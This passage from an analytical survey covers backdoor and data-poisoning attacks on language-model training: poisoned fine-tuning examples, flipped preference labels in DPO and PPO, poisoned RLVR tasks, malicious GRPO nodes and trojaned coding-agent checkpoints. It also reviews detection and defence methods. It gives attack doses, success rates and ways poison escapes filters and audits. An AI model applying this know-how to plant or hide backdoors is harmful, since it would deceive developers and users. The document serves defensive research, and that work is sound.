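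Some developers have a language model rewrite benchmark questions before training on them, then discard any that remain too close to the originals. The attack still succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time despite both steps. Rewriting completely erased some kinds of trigger but left others almost untouched. The researchers ran each configuration only once, and they measured the rise in scores but didn't test whether higher scores would persuade anyone to adopt the data.

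It is less clear how far such a backdoor spreads. The newer attacks worked on unseen prompts, but these were of the same general kind as the training prompts. The results are therefore consistent with Rando and Tramèr's finding that a backdoor planted through fine-tuning alone did not extend to unfamiliar topics.

A reviewer can often spot a poisoned example by reading it, since a detailed answer to a harmful request stands out among refusals. Poisoned examples that trained models to refuse harmless questions about sensitive subjects, as in one task in the benchmark study, are harder to spot because a needless refusal looks like excessive caution. An automatic filter for unusual wording caught 2.8 per cent of the poisoned examples in one task and none in the other two, because the poisoned text was more ordinary than the clean text.

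### What later training removes

Sanderson and colleagues planted backdoors with example answers, but clean DPO or clean PPO reduced the backdoors' success rate to nearly zero in all four models. In the smallest model, clean DPO left no measurable backdoor even when 4 per cent of the refusal examples had been poisoned.

This contrasts with the command-line agents, whose backdoor survived clean training intact. The two studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the content of the clean data probably matters a great deal. Sanderson and colleagues' clean preference data was about harmlessness, so it bore directly on the behaviour the attacker wanted, even though none of it contained the trigger. Training an agent to use a command line puts much less pressure on it to unlearn a hidden command. If this explains the contrast, developers can expect later training to correct only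 the behaviours it covers. Even that is not guaranteed, since Hubinger, Denison and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that some backdoors persisted through safety training.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean alignment deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it, but their evidence is thin. In the combined attacks described below, the models went straight from poisoned fine-tuning to poisoned preference training, with no clean training in between that could have deactivated the backdoor. A three-stage run on Llama-3 8B comes closer to testing the claim, because it included clean DPO between poisoned fine-tuning and PPO with a poisoned reward model. The final stage did not restore the backdoor, which looks more like removal than deactivation, at least when 5 per cent of the reward model's pairs are false.

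### Attacks that fail alone and succeed together

Under PPO, false labels alone had almost no effect either, but the combination described earlier, with the same trigger in both stages, succeeded on Llama-3 8B and the two larger Qwen models. The example answers made harmful behaviour common, and the false labels kept PPO from removing it.

Qwen3 1.7B was an exception and resisted even the combined attack under PPO. Sanderson and colleagues attribute this to its limited capacity. (The paper also labels its grid of PPO results, in which the combination mostly works, as coming from this same model. The two statements can't both be right, so it is uncertain which model produced the near-zero result for false labels alone.)

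DPO behaved differently, because flipped labels were enough without any help. On the smallest Qwen model, the results were as follows:

| Refusal examples poisoned in fine-tuning | Preference pairs flipped in DPO | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The percentages refer to different datasets. Half a per cent of the refusal examples is about 23 examples, whereas 1 per cent of the harmlessness pairs is several hundred. Sanderson and colleagues nevertheless compare the second and fourth rows as equal budgets of 1.5 per cent and call the two contributions additive. The last row also shows that the preference labels account for most of the attack's success, since success fell with fewer flips even though the first stage contained four times as much poison.

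These results assume some coordination. In a test on Llama-3 8B, two attackers worked independently, each with a different trigger. One poisoned 1 per cent of the refusal examples, and the other then poisoned either 1 per cent of the DPO pairs or 3 per cent of the reward model's pairs. In the DPO version, both triggers made the answers worse, as scored by a clean reward model, and the later attacker's trigger had by far the larger effect. In the PPO version, the first trigger had no measurable effect and the second had almost none. The poisoning rates were lower than in the successful PPO attack, so the different triggers may not fully explain the weaker effect. Still, two independent attackers seem much less dangerous than one who can poison both stages.

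### What separate tests miss

Testing data sources one at a time can miss the harm they do together. Suppose a developer buys example answers from one company and preference labels from another, and wants to know how much corruption each source could contain before it did harm. The obvious test is to plant a known backdoor in one source, keep the other clean and check the finished model. With PPO, the example answers would pass with 2 per cent poisoned and the preference labels with 5 per cent, but a model trained on both poisoned sources would be unsafe.

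Sanderson and colleagues call this the single-attacker illusion. The tolerance for poisoning measured at one stage holds only if the other stages stay as they were during the test. A developer with three outside sources would have to test seven combinations of poisoned and clean stages, instead of testing three stages one at a time. The developer would also have to test the order of the stages, because a clean DPO stage in the middle blocked an attack that otherwise worked.

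Testing on a smaller model instead would take less compute, but it could mislead in the same way. A developer who tested the combined PPO attack on Qwen3 1.7B would have seen no effect and might then have trained a vulnerable 8-billion-parameter model.

PPO withstood flipped labels better than DPO did, but only because the fine-tuned model was clean. A developer cannot check that from the reward model's training data, so the results also qualify the common view that PPO is the safer choice.

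### Do verifiable rewards remove the risk?

Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments because an attacker has no preference labels to flip when scores are rule-based. Their argument also assumes a central training system and a trusted provider of computing power.

Even with purely rule-based scores, an attacker may be able to influence the tasks or the answers. GRPO turns each score $r_i$ into an *advantage*, which says how strongly to reinforce or discourage that answer:

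$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the average score of the answers to one prompt and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. If a share $p$ of the answers earn 1 point and the rest earn 0, then $\mu_r = p$ and $\sigma_r=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

When one answer in a group of eight is right, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38, so training strongly reinforces rare successes. If all eight answers fail, their scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from the group. The advantage applies to the whole answer, including parts that the checker never examined.

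Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, studied an attacker who contributes tasks to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The attacker controlled 200 tasks in training sets of about 8,000 to 13,000, covering mathematics, science or programming. The attacker did not alter the checker, the model's answers or anyone else's tasks, and no score was false. Each of the attacker's tasks joined an ordinary checkable question to a harmful request, so that a model that refused would normally lose the point for the question. By rewarding correct answers, as the developer intended, the checker also rewarded compliance with the harmful request.

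After training with GRPO on poisoned data, five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers to between 60.5 and 76.3 per cent of harmful requests containing the trigger, compared with 10.7 to 25.8 per cent for the same models trained on clean tasks. The average difference is about 54 percentage points, less than the 73 per cent loss of safety reported in the paper's abstract. On prompts without the trigger, safety scores stayed within a point of those of the cleanly trained models, and accuracy on ordinary tasks hardly changed, so a developer watching the usual measures would not have noticed the attack.

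The attack still needed some existing compliance to amplify, and the models already complied with 9 to 25 per cent of the triggered requests before training. At 9 per cent, a group of eight answers has about an even chance of containing at least one that complies, so the optimizer would soon have had examples to reinforce. Guo and colleagues similarly describe harmful behaviour in aligned models as suppressed rather than erased.

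Adding clean tasks did not weaken the attack. Training on the 200 poisoned tasks alone gave success rates of 58.9 to 76.9 per cent, and adding 40 to 65 times as many clean tasks raised the rate slightly in 14 of 15 cases. The clean tasks were about mathematics, science and code, so this fits the earlier finding that honest data on other subjects offers little protection. Guo and colleagues say that 200 poisoned tasks are enough whatever the size of the dataset, but the sizes they tested varied by less than a factor of two.

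**Poisoned answers.** *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) drops the assumption that all the computers used in training can be trusted. In decentralised GRPO, several computers, called nodes, write answers to the training prompts and share them. Each node then scores all the answers and updates its own copy of the model. The attacker ran a quarter of the nodes and so controlled a quarter of the answers. It also had the reference answers and worked solutions to the tasks. It could not change the scores, which the honest nodes calculated for themselves with the agreed rule.

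The attacker's answers were correct in the parts the reward rule checked and carried unwanted material elsewhere. Suppose a prompt has twelve answers, three from the attacker and nine from honest nodes, and only three of the honest answers are correct. The attacker has then written a quarter of all the answers but half of those that earn the reward, and GRPO reinforces everything in the rewarded answers, including the unwanted material.

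Blagoev and colleagues tested this on models with 1.5 billion parameters and averaged the results over five runs. An irrelevant phrase spread to almost all the honest models' answers within about 40 rounds of training. A piece of false arithmetic reached about 90 per cent, and an unwanted addition to programs appeared in just over half. Another attack more than doubled the length of the answers, much as RankPoison lengthened them by flipping labels. The researchers report that the attack also succeeds on larger models.

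Unlike a score-only attacker, this attacker supplies answers from outside the model, so the model can learn from behaviour that it would never have produced itself. In that respect the attack resembles poisoned supervised fine-tuning in which the model imitates the examples that the checker approves.

Every score in both studies was true, so neither is reward poisoning in the strict sense. The attackers found ways to earn true scores for something the developer didn't want, which is closer to reward hacking arranged by an outsider. Sanderson and colleagues are right that rule-based scores leave no preference labels for dishonest annotators to corrupt, but poisoned data can still compromise the training.

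To falsify a verifiable reward itself, an attacker would have to alter the reference answers or the checker. Koh and colleagues altered the reference answers given to a prompt optimizer and planted a working backdoor on short-answer questions. Such tampering is easier to prove than a false preference, because anyone who can solve the problem can show that the reference answer is wrong. An annotator who chose the worse of two answers may have sincerely preferred it, and nobody can show otherwise.

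### A learned preference may not reach the answers

Poisoned preference data also has a weakness. In the DPO experiment mentioned earlier, from *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the attacker wrote the answers hostile to AI and so had more control than someone who only flips labels. Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5 7B both learned to prefer those answers in nearly all of the poisoned pairs.

When the models wrote their own answers to new prompts about AI, however, only 30 per cent of Pythia's answers and 7 per cent of Qwen's were hostile, up from 1 per cent for both. Supervised fine-tuning with the same kind of trigger and the same poisoning rate had succeeded almost every time, but in that test the model only had to label a text as negative, which is easier than generating a hostile opinion.

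The DPO loss allows such a gap because it depends on the difference between two log-probabilities. Suppose a model gives the attacker's answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected answer −50. If training moves these to −62 and −80, the model now assigns the attacker's answer a much higher probability than the rejected one, even though it is about seven times less likely to write the attacker's answer than before.

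This makes it puzzling that Sanderson and colleagues reached 100 per cent with 2 per cent of the pairs. One possible explanation is that the effect of making the rejected answer less likely depends on the alternatives. If a model stops refusing a harmful request, the main alternative is to comply, but if it stops giving one neutral answer about AI, it can still give many others. DPO may therefore be easier to poison when the attacker wants to remove a habit rather than add one. Neither study tested this, and they also differed in their models, triggers and amounts of training.

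### When the attacker supplies the model

Many developers skip most of these stages by starting from a model that someone else has trained. Microsoft's security researchers and its AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their flaws, addressed this risk for coding agents in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026). They discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to malicious activity, including running an attacker's code on a victim's machine.

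*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with Microsoft's report, tested an attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes the result. The attacker controls all of the additional training, including the data and the method. Poisoned example answers taught coding agents to issue a harmful command when a trigger appeared in their working material, with success rates of up to 96.2 per cent. The fine-tuning also made the agents worse at ordinary programming. A short round of reinforcement learning restored their ability without removing the backdoor, and some poisoned models then outperformed the clean ones on standard tests.

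This experiment doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive if a cautious developer downloaded the model and trained it further on clean data. The attacker ran both stages and could check that the backdoor was still there before publishing. The result therefore doesn't contradict Sanderson and colleagues' finding that clean PPO did not leave backdoors in place.

False preference labels would be a roundabout method for an attacker with this much access. Reward poisoning is more useful to people who can't write the training text, such as annotators, users and intruders in a scoring service. Coding agents make poisoning more dangerous at every stage, because a model that acts on a computer can do damage before anyone reads its output.

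### The stages side by side

The doses below come from different models, behaviours and tests, so they indicate rough scale and do not rank the stages.

| What the attacker poisons | Access needed | Dose and result | How far the effect spread | Survival through later training | What a reviewer would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | A web page that the developer collects | 250 documents for gibberish (Souly and colleagues); 0.1% of the corpus for a hidden command, with 92% success at 4B (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*) | Potentially any behaviour that text can demonstrate | The hidden command survived clean training as an agent | Readable documents, lost in a vast corpus |
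| Example answers | Whole examples in the fine-tuning data | 2% of refusal examples, or 90, for over 90% success (Sanderson and colleagues); 2% to 10% of examples for 82% to 100% (*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*) | New prompts of a similar kind; not unfamiliar topics in Rando and Tramèr's test | Near zero after clean DPO or PPO on harmlessness data | A wrong answer, often recognisable when read |
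| Preference labels, with a reward model and PPO | Labels, and usually a trigger in the prompts | 5% worked for Rando and Tramèr, who also poisoned fine-tuning; 5% failed for Sanderson and colleagues when fine-tuning was clean | Unfamiliar prompts and topics | Little tested; this stage usually comes late | Two genuine answers in the wrong order |
| Preference labels, with DPO | Labels, and usually a trigger in the prompts | 2% for 100% success at 1.7B (Sanderson and colleagues) | New harmful requests | Lasted through PPO with a poisoned reward model | Two genuine answers in the wrong order |
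| Preference pairs written by the attacker, with DPO | Whole pairs in the preference data | 10% for 7% or 30% success (*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*) | Only partly to newly written answers | No clear evidence | A slanted answer marked as better |
| Tasks for verifiable rewards | A few contributed tasks; all scores stay true | 200 tasks, about 2%, for 61% to 76% success (Guo and colleagues) | Several kinds of harmful request | No clear evidence | Odd tasks with correct reference answers |
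| Shared answers in decentralised GRPO | A share of the nodes; all scores stay true | 25% of answers, for just over 50% to almost 100% success (Blagoev and colleagues) | The honest nodes' own answers | No clear evidence | Correct results with unwanted material around them |

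## How can poisoned feedback be detected or made harmless?

Flipped preference labels are hard for a reviewer to spot because the answers are genuine and only the order of some is wrong. A developer's routine checks do little better. Accuracy tests miss backdoors in both reward models and finished models because a backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour intact. Fu and colleagues found that, without the trigger, the quality of poisoned models typically stayed within 2 per cent of a clean model's. Training on poisoned data can even look like an improvement. In the DPO experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, both poisoned models' scores on the developer's benchmark still rose.

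Filters for harmful text don't help with safety data, which has to contain harmful answers so that raters can reject them. These filters also miss flipped labels, because flipping a label adds no text. Attackers who write their own answers can make them look ordinary. Baumgärtner and colleagues used poisoned answers that were close in wording and meaning to the ones raters had preferred.

Some poisoned labels are hard to distinguish from honest disagreement. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 comparisons contains 500 false labels, and honest raters vote against the majority 16 per cent of the time, a rate that matches InstructGPT's contractors. Even a perfect list of the labels that go against the majority would have about 16,400 entries, and only 3 per cent of them would be malicious.

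### Controls at collection

The published attacks described so far were tested without controls on who could submit feedback, so calculation is currently the best way to estimate how much such controls would help.

**Limiting ratings per account** forces an attacker to obtain more accounts. In the DPO experiments by Pathmanathan and colleagues, the informed attacker needed about 212 false pairs and the uninformed one about 1,700. With a limit of 50 ratings per account, the informed attacker would need 5 accounts and the uninformed one 34. The limit helps only if accounts are hard to create, and it also discards feedback from the most active honest users.

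**Separating prompt writers from raters** stops a dishonest rater from planting a trigger. This may matter more than any numerical limit. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that an informed attacker had to corrupt 25 per cent of the pairs without a trigger and about 0.5 per cent with one, though the two figures come from different models. They urge developers to check prompts for tampering. Separating the roles makes long conversations harder to collect, and it would not have stopped RankPoison, whose attacker did not alter prompts.

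**Overlapping raters** reduce the influence of each vote. If three randomly assigned people label every pair and the majority decides, a malicious 5 per cent of raters who vote together hold a majority on only 0.7 per cent of pairs. A lone attacker on a panel still has some influence because honest raters make mistakes. If each honest rater is wrong 16 per cent of the time, the wrong answer wins on 29 per cent of pairs where the attacker votes for it, compared with 7 per cent on an honest panel. One bad vote therefore changes the result about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent when a pair has a single rater. This requires three times as many labels.

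Having several people label the same prompts might do more against backdoors, because sending a prompt that contains the trigger to two other people would add the honest labels such prompts lack. For thumbs-up ratings, though, this would mean showing private conversations to strangers.

**Records of origin** let a developer who discovers dishonest feedback withdraw everything from the same source, though the records alone don't reveal which feedback is dishonest. Fu and colleagues note that model owners usually lack a full history of their preference data. With such a history, a developer could retrain a small reward model without each supplier's data in turn and see whose removal changes the scores on sensitive prompts. This method requires one training run per supplier and conflicts with the practice of disconnecting users' ratings from their accounts.

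### Filtering the data

Anomaly detection assumes that the model responds differently to poisoned examples than to clean ones. Researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several on preference data in which 5 per cent of the pairs were poisoned.

A spectral filter finds the direction in which the model's internal representations of the examples vary most and removes the examples furthest along it. Poisoned examples tend to lie far along that direction in image classifiers, but in the language models they overlapped with the clean ones. A gradient filter groups examples by how each would change the model's last layer and removes small, isolated groups. The groups that were mostly poison held only one to five examples each, so removing them would have made almost no difference.

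A loss filter removes the examples that the model fits worst, on the theory that false labels contradict the rest of the data. On Mistral 7B, removing the worst-fitting tenth missed most of the poison in all three attacks tested. Removing the *best*-fitting examples did poorly against an attack that chose examples at random and against one informed attack, but it caught about 60 per cent of the poison from the other informed attack. It probably worked there because a model that has learned what the trigger means predicts the reversed labels, so the poisoned examples fit well.

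Catching 60 per cent of the false labels would not have been enough. If the filter removed a tenth of the 42,537 pairs in total, it would have discarded about 1,280 false labels and nearly 3,000 unpoisoned pairs. The 850 or so false labels left would make up 2.2 per cent of the remaining data, more than four times the share that had worked for the informed attacker on Llama 2 7B.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, instead examine the reward model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites this activity as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable idea, such as refusing to give illegal guidance. From 16,384 features, the researchers kept 32 that differed between chosen and rejected answers and that GPT-4o rated as strongly related to safety. They used these features to score how much safer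 the chosen answer in each pair looks than the rejected one. They then removed the lowest-scoring pairs from a dataset of about 102,000 and trained new reward models on the rest. The table shows the new models' accuracy on a safety test.

| Pairs removed | 1B reward model | 3B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| 4%, at random | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| 4%, by the reward model's own scores | 92.8% | 94.5% |
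| 4%, by SAFER | 94.2% | 96.5% |
| 10%, by SAFER | 93.4% | 95.8% |

The gains are small, and the 1B model's accuracy varied between 91.2 and 93.0 per cent under random removal alone. Nobody had planted poison in this data, so the experiment shows that SAFER can find unhelpful labels but leaves open whether it can find hostile ones. SAFER also misjudges some honest labels. In one published example, it gave a negative score to a pair in which the rater had preferred useful advice on creating a menacing atmosphere in a story to a needless refusal.

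The autoencoder took only about 15 hours on a consumer graphics card, but nobody has tried the method on a large reward model. A more serious drawback is that an attacker with access to the data can use the same scores. When Shi and colleagues used them to guide an attack that flipped 5 per cent of the labels, the 1B model's safety accuracy fell to 71.8 per cent, while its score on ordinary chat did not fall.

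### Changing how the model learns

A developer can also leave suspicious labels in the data and use a training method that gives them less influence. Fu and colleagues compared DPO with four alternatives on Llama 2 7B, using triggered attacks on helpfulness and harmlessness. The figures are averages over the two attacks.

| Training method | Drop in quality with the trigger, in points | Change without the trigger, in points |
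|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| IPO | 22.7 | 11.6 |
| rDPO | 28.6 | 4.9 |
| SimPO | 27.6 | 4.3 |
| SLiC-HF | 28.4 | 4.6 |

IPO (identity preference optimization) aims for a fixed gap between two answers, whereas DPO keeps widening it. Fu and colleagues think IPO resisted better because it overfits less. However, the poisoned IPO model changed the most on prompts without the trigger, by 21 points on helpfulness compared with 12 for DPO. Some of its apparent resistance may therefore come from a backdoor that is less specific to the trigger. A developer would notice such a backdoor more easily, but it could affect every user.

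rDPO, a version built for noisy labels, barely helped. It assumes that errors fall at random, and an attacker's don't. (Fu and colleagues describe it as more vulnerable than DPO, but on average their own figures put it slightly ahead.)

**Removing the most influential pairs.** Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, build on the fixed gradient shift that each flip causes in log-linear DPO. Its size is the same whichever answer the label favours, so a defender can calculate it from data that may already be poisoned. Their method, Trim-K, removes the $K$ pairs with the largest possible shifts without guessing which labels are false. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. If $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$th largest shift among $N$ pairs, then after any attack with up to $K$ flips, the gradient differs from the clean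 one by at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{K s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{loss of clean data}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}}_{\text{flips that survive}}$$

This guarantee is less reassuring than it looks, because in ordinary DPO $K$ flips can shift the average gradient by at most $\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}/N$, which is already part of the first term. Trimming improves the guarantee only if the removed pairs carry much the same information as the rest, so that removing them does less harm than the formula allows for.

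The main experiment used 160,000 preference pairs, with 30 per cent of the labels flipped, and simple policies built on fixed text features. The researchers measured how far each policy diverged from one trained on clean labels. When the attack flipped the most influential pairs, trimming cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This was the defence's best case, because trimming removes those same pairs. Against an attack aimed at a particular policy, the researchers added a penalty that holds the model near its starting point, and trimming reduced the divergence only from 0.130 to 0.118.

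The developer has to guess an upper limit on the number of flipped labels, and the guarantee no longer holds if the guess is too low. A guess that is too high wastes clean data. On three datasets, the versions with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when 20 to 30 per cent of labels were false, but at smaller shares the defence could do more harm than the attack. This is a problem because most successful backdoors need a share of 5 per cent or less.

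**Asking many times.** Yang, Lyu and colleagues, in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, consider feedback that arrives while the model trains. The learner compares each new behaviour with a reference $m$ times, and the attacker can falsify at most $C$ of those votes. The defence assumes that the developer knows $C$. It raises the average vote $\bar o$ for the new behaviour to

$$\bar o + \frac{C}{C+m}\,(1-\bar o)$$

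This correction never changes the order of two behaviours, so it cannot undo a reversal. Protection comes instead from making $m$ much larger than $C$.

In a simulated grid of 11 by 11 squares, the defended learner took the best action 97.72 per cent of the time under attack, the same rate as an ordinary learner that was not attacked. But the paper's formulas and settings imply about 8 trillion comparisons for each behaviour, of which the attacker could falsify about 5 million, or fewer than one in a million. Fewer comparisons might be enough, since the theorem gives a sufficient number rather than a minimum, but the experiment gives little evidence of how the defence would perform with the handful of votes that a real preference pair receives.

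**Bounding an attacker who adapts.** The certificates against label flips described earlier concern a finished dataset and one target policy. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, allow an attacker to watch the training and choose each false example in response. At each step, the learner receives a false example with a fixed probability. Let $h(\theta)$ be the harm done by a model with parameters $\theta$, let $\theta'$ be its parameters after the next update, and let $\lambda$ be any function of the parameters. Then over a long run

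$$\text{average harm}\;\le\;\sup_{\theta,\,z}\Big\{h(\theta)+\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda(\theta')\big]-\lambda(\theta)\Big\}$$

where $z$ is the attacker's example. The proof idea is bookkeeping. When we add up the steps, each $\lambda(\theta')$ cancels the next step's $\lambda(\theta)$, and only the harm remains. The average therefore cannot exceed the worst value that any single step can reach. The researchers look for the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest bound, then use the bound to choose the learning rate and the strength of a penalty on large parameters.

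Bose and colleagues applied this method to a public dataset of helpfulness and correctness ratings. Badly chosen settings left the reward model open to attack, and better settings lowered the bound. The reward model was a linear function of features from BERT, an older language model, and they leave deep networks to future work. The bound covers only the reward model, not a chatbot trained on its scores, and a reward model trained with settings that resist poison tends to learn less from honest ratings.

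### Keeping sources apart

Baumgärtner and colleagues found that a clean reward model weakens an attack on the example answers. They took language models from their fully poisoned runs and used a clean reward model to choose among the answers. It seldom picked answers with the mentions the attacker wanted until most of the answers contained them. They therefore suggest using different data sources for fine-tuning and for the reward model, or at least a trusted source for the reward model.

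This was only a simulation. They did not retrain the language model on the clean reward model's choices, which might have reduced the mentions further. The protection also depends on which answers the clean reward model scores highly. Even without poisoning, it scored the attacker's answers above the ones raters had chosen in 22 per cent of comparisons on one dataset and 65 per cent on the other. A language model wrote the attacker's answers, while the originals in the second dataset came from Reddit, so the attacker's answers may simply have been better written.

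Using fresh prompts for PPO is a cheaper form of separation, but Sanderson and colleagues, like Rando and Tramèr, reused the poisoned data at that stage, so neither study tested how well it works. An attacker who can reach both sources defeats any such separation.

Combining several independent scores for the same answer can limit the damage from a corrupted scoring service. Marking the boundaries of users' text does not address this threat. In the earlier example of swapped scores, averaging one honest scorer with one corrupted one would make the two answers' scores equal, and the harmful answer would stay at 5 per cent instead of rising to 74. With two honest scorers out of three, taking the median score for each answer would restore the full gap between the honest scores. An average would be less safe because the corrupted service could shift it by reporting an extreme number.

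Each extra scorer requires more computation, and scorers trained on the same public dataset may have learned from the same poisoned examples. Legitimate scorers also disagree. Zhao and colleagues' helpfulness and correctness metrics seemed to treat refusals differently, so flagging every disagreement would raise many false alarms.

### Testing the finished model

People who had no part in the training feedback can check a sample of the model's answers for unwanted behaviour. If a behaviour appears in 1 per cent of answers, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one case. If the old model already showed the behaviour and its rate has risen from 1 to 2 per cent, they need about 2,300 answers from each of the old and new models for an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

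Random sampling is almost useless against a backdoor, since the sample will not contain the trigger. Fu and colleagues tested a trigger that depended on the year stated in the prompt. Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the earlier years and 27 for the years linked to the poison. It was also low, at 28 and 32, for two later years that never appeared in training. A model like this could pass every test before release and deteriorate afterwards. But this spread to other years could also help auditors, who need not guess the exact trigger if a similar one also works.

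An audit may also reveal a problem without showing what caused it. The developer can still restore an older model or train the current one further on clean data about the affected behaviour. In Sanderson and colleagues' tests, this further training removed most of the backdoor. To find the labels responsible, the developer still needs records of where they came from.

### Attackers who know the defence

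A fixed attack is an easy test, since a real attacker may study the defence first. Most of these methods have faced nothing harder.

| Defence | Attack in the experiments | Attackers covered by a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral, gradient and loss filters | Fixed, not built to evade them | None |
| SAFER | No planted attack | None |
| IPO and other alternatives to DPO | Fixed | None |
| Trim-K | Fixed | Any choice of up to $K$ flips, for log-linear policies |
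| Repeated comparisons | Fixed | Any attacker within the known limit |
| Certified online learning | Label flips, and attacks that read the model's parameters at each step | Any adaptive attacker within set limits, for linear models |
| Separate data | Fixed, with a simulated defence | None |

The filters' failures are more informative than their successes, because the poison that got past them was not designed to evade them. The proofs cover cleverer attackers, but only for models much simpler than a chatbot.

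### The cost to minority views

Any defence that discards unusual labels also discards sincere dissent. Suppose 90 raters prefer one answer to a contested question and 10 prefer another, and the policy starts out giving both equally often. Without a filter, training at $\beta = 0.5$ squares the 9 to 1 ratio of votes, so the policy gives the minority's answer only 1.2 per cent of the time. If a filter removes half of the minority's votes, that share falls to 0.3 per cent.

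Screening raters instead of labels can be worse. Suppose honest raters agree with their colleagues 73 per cent of the time. An attacker who lies on 2 per cent of comparisons would still agree about 72 per cent of the time and go unnoticed. A rater with sincere but unusual values would stand out on every contested question, so the screen could remove that rater while missing the attacker.

Removing rare labels can also discard information that common ones lack. Shi and colleagues found that SAFER's benefit peaked when they removed 4 per cent of the pairs, and they attribute the decline beyond that point to the loss of informative boundary cases. They raise a similar concern about COBRA, a 2025 framework that counters malicious feedback with a consensus-based reward, warning that methods that rely on aggregate statistics may overlook unusual but valuable judgements.

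A developer could send suspicious labels for a second opinion instead of deleting them. In the dataset of 100,000 comparisons described earlier, two more raters for each of the 16,400 dissenting labels would add about a third to the labelling bill. If those raters came from the general pool, they would mostly repeat the majority's view. To tell a minority opinion from a false label, the developer would need some raters who share the first rater's background, so it would have to know something about its raters' backgrounds.
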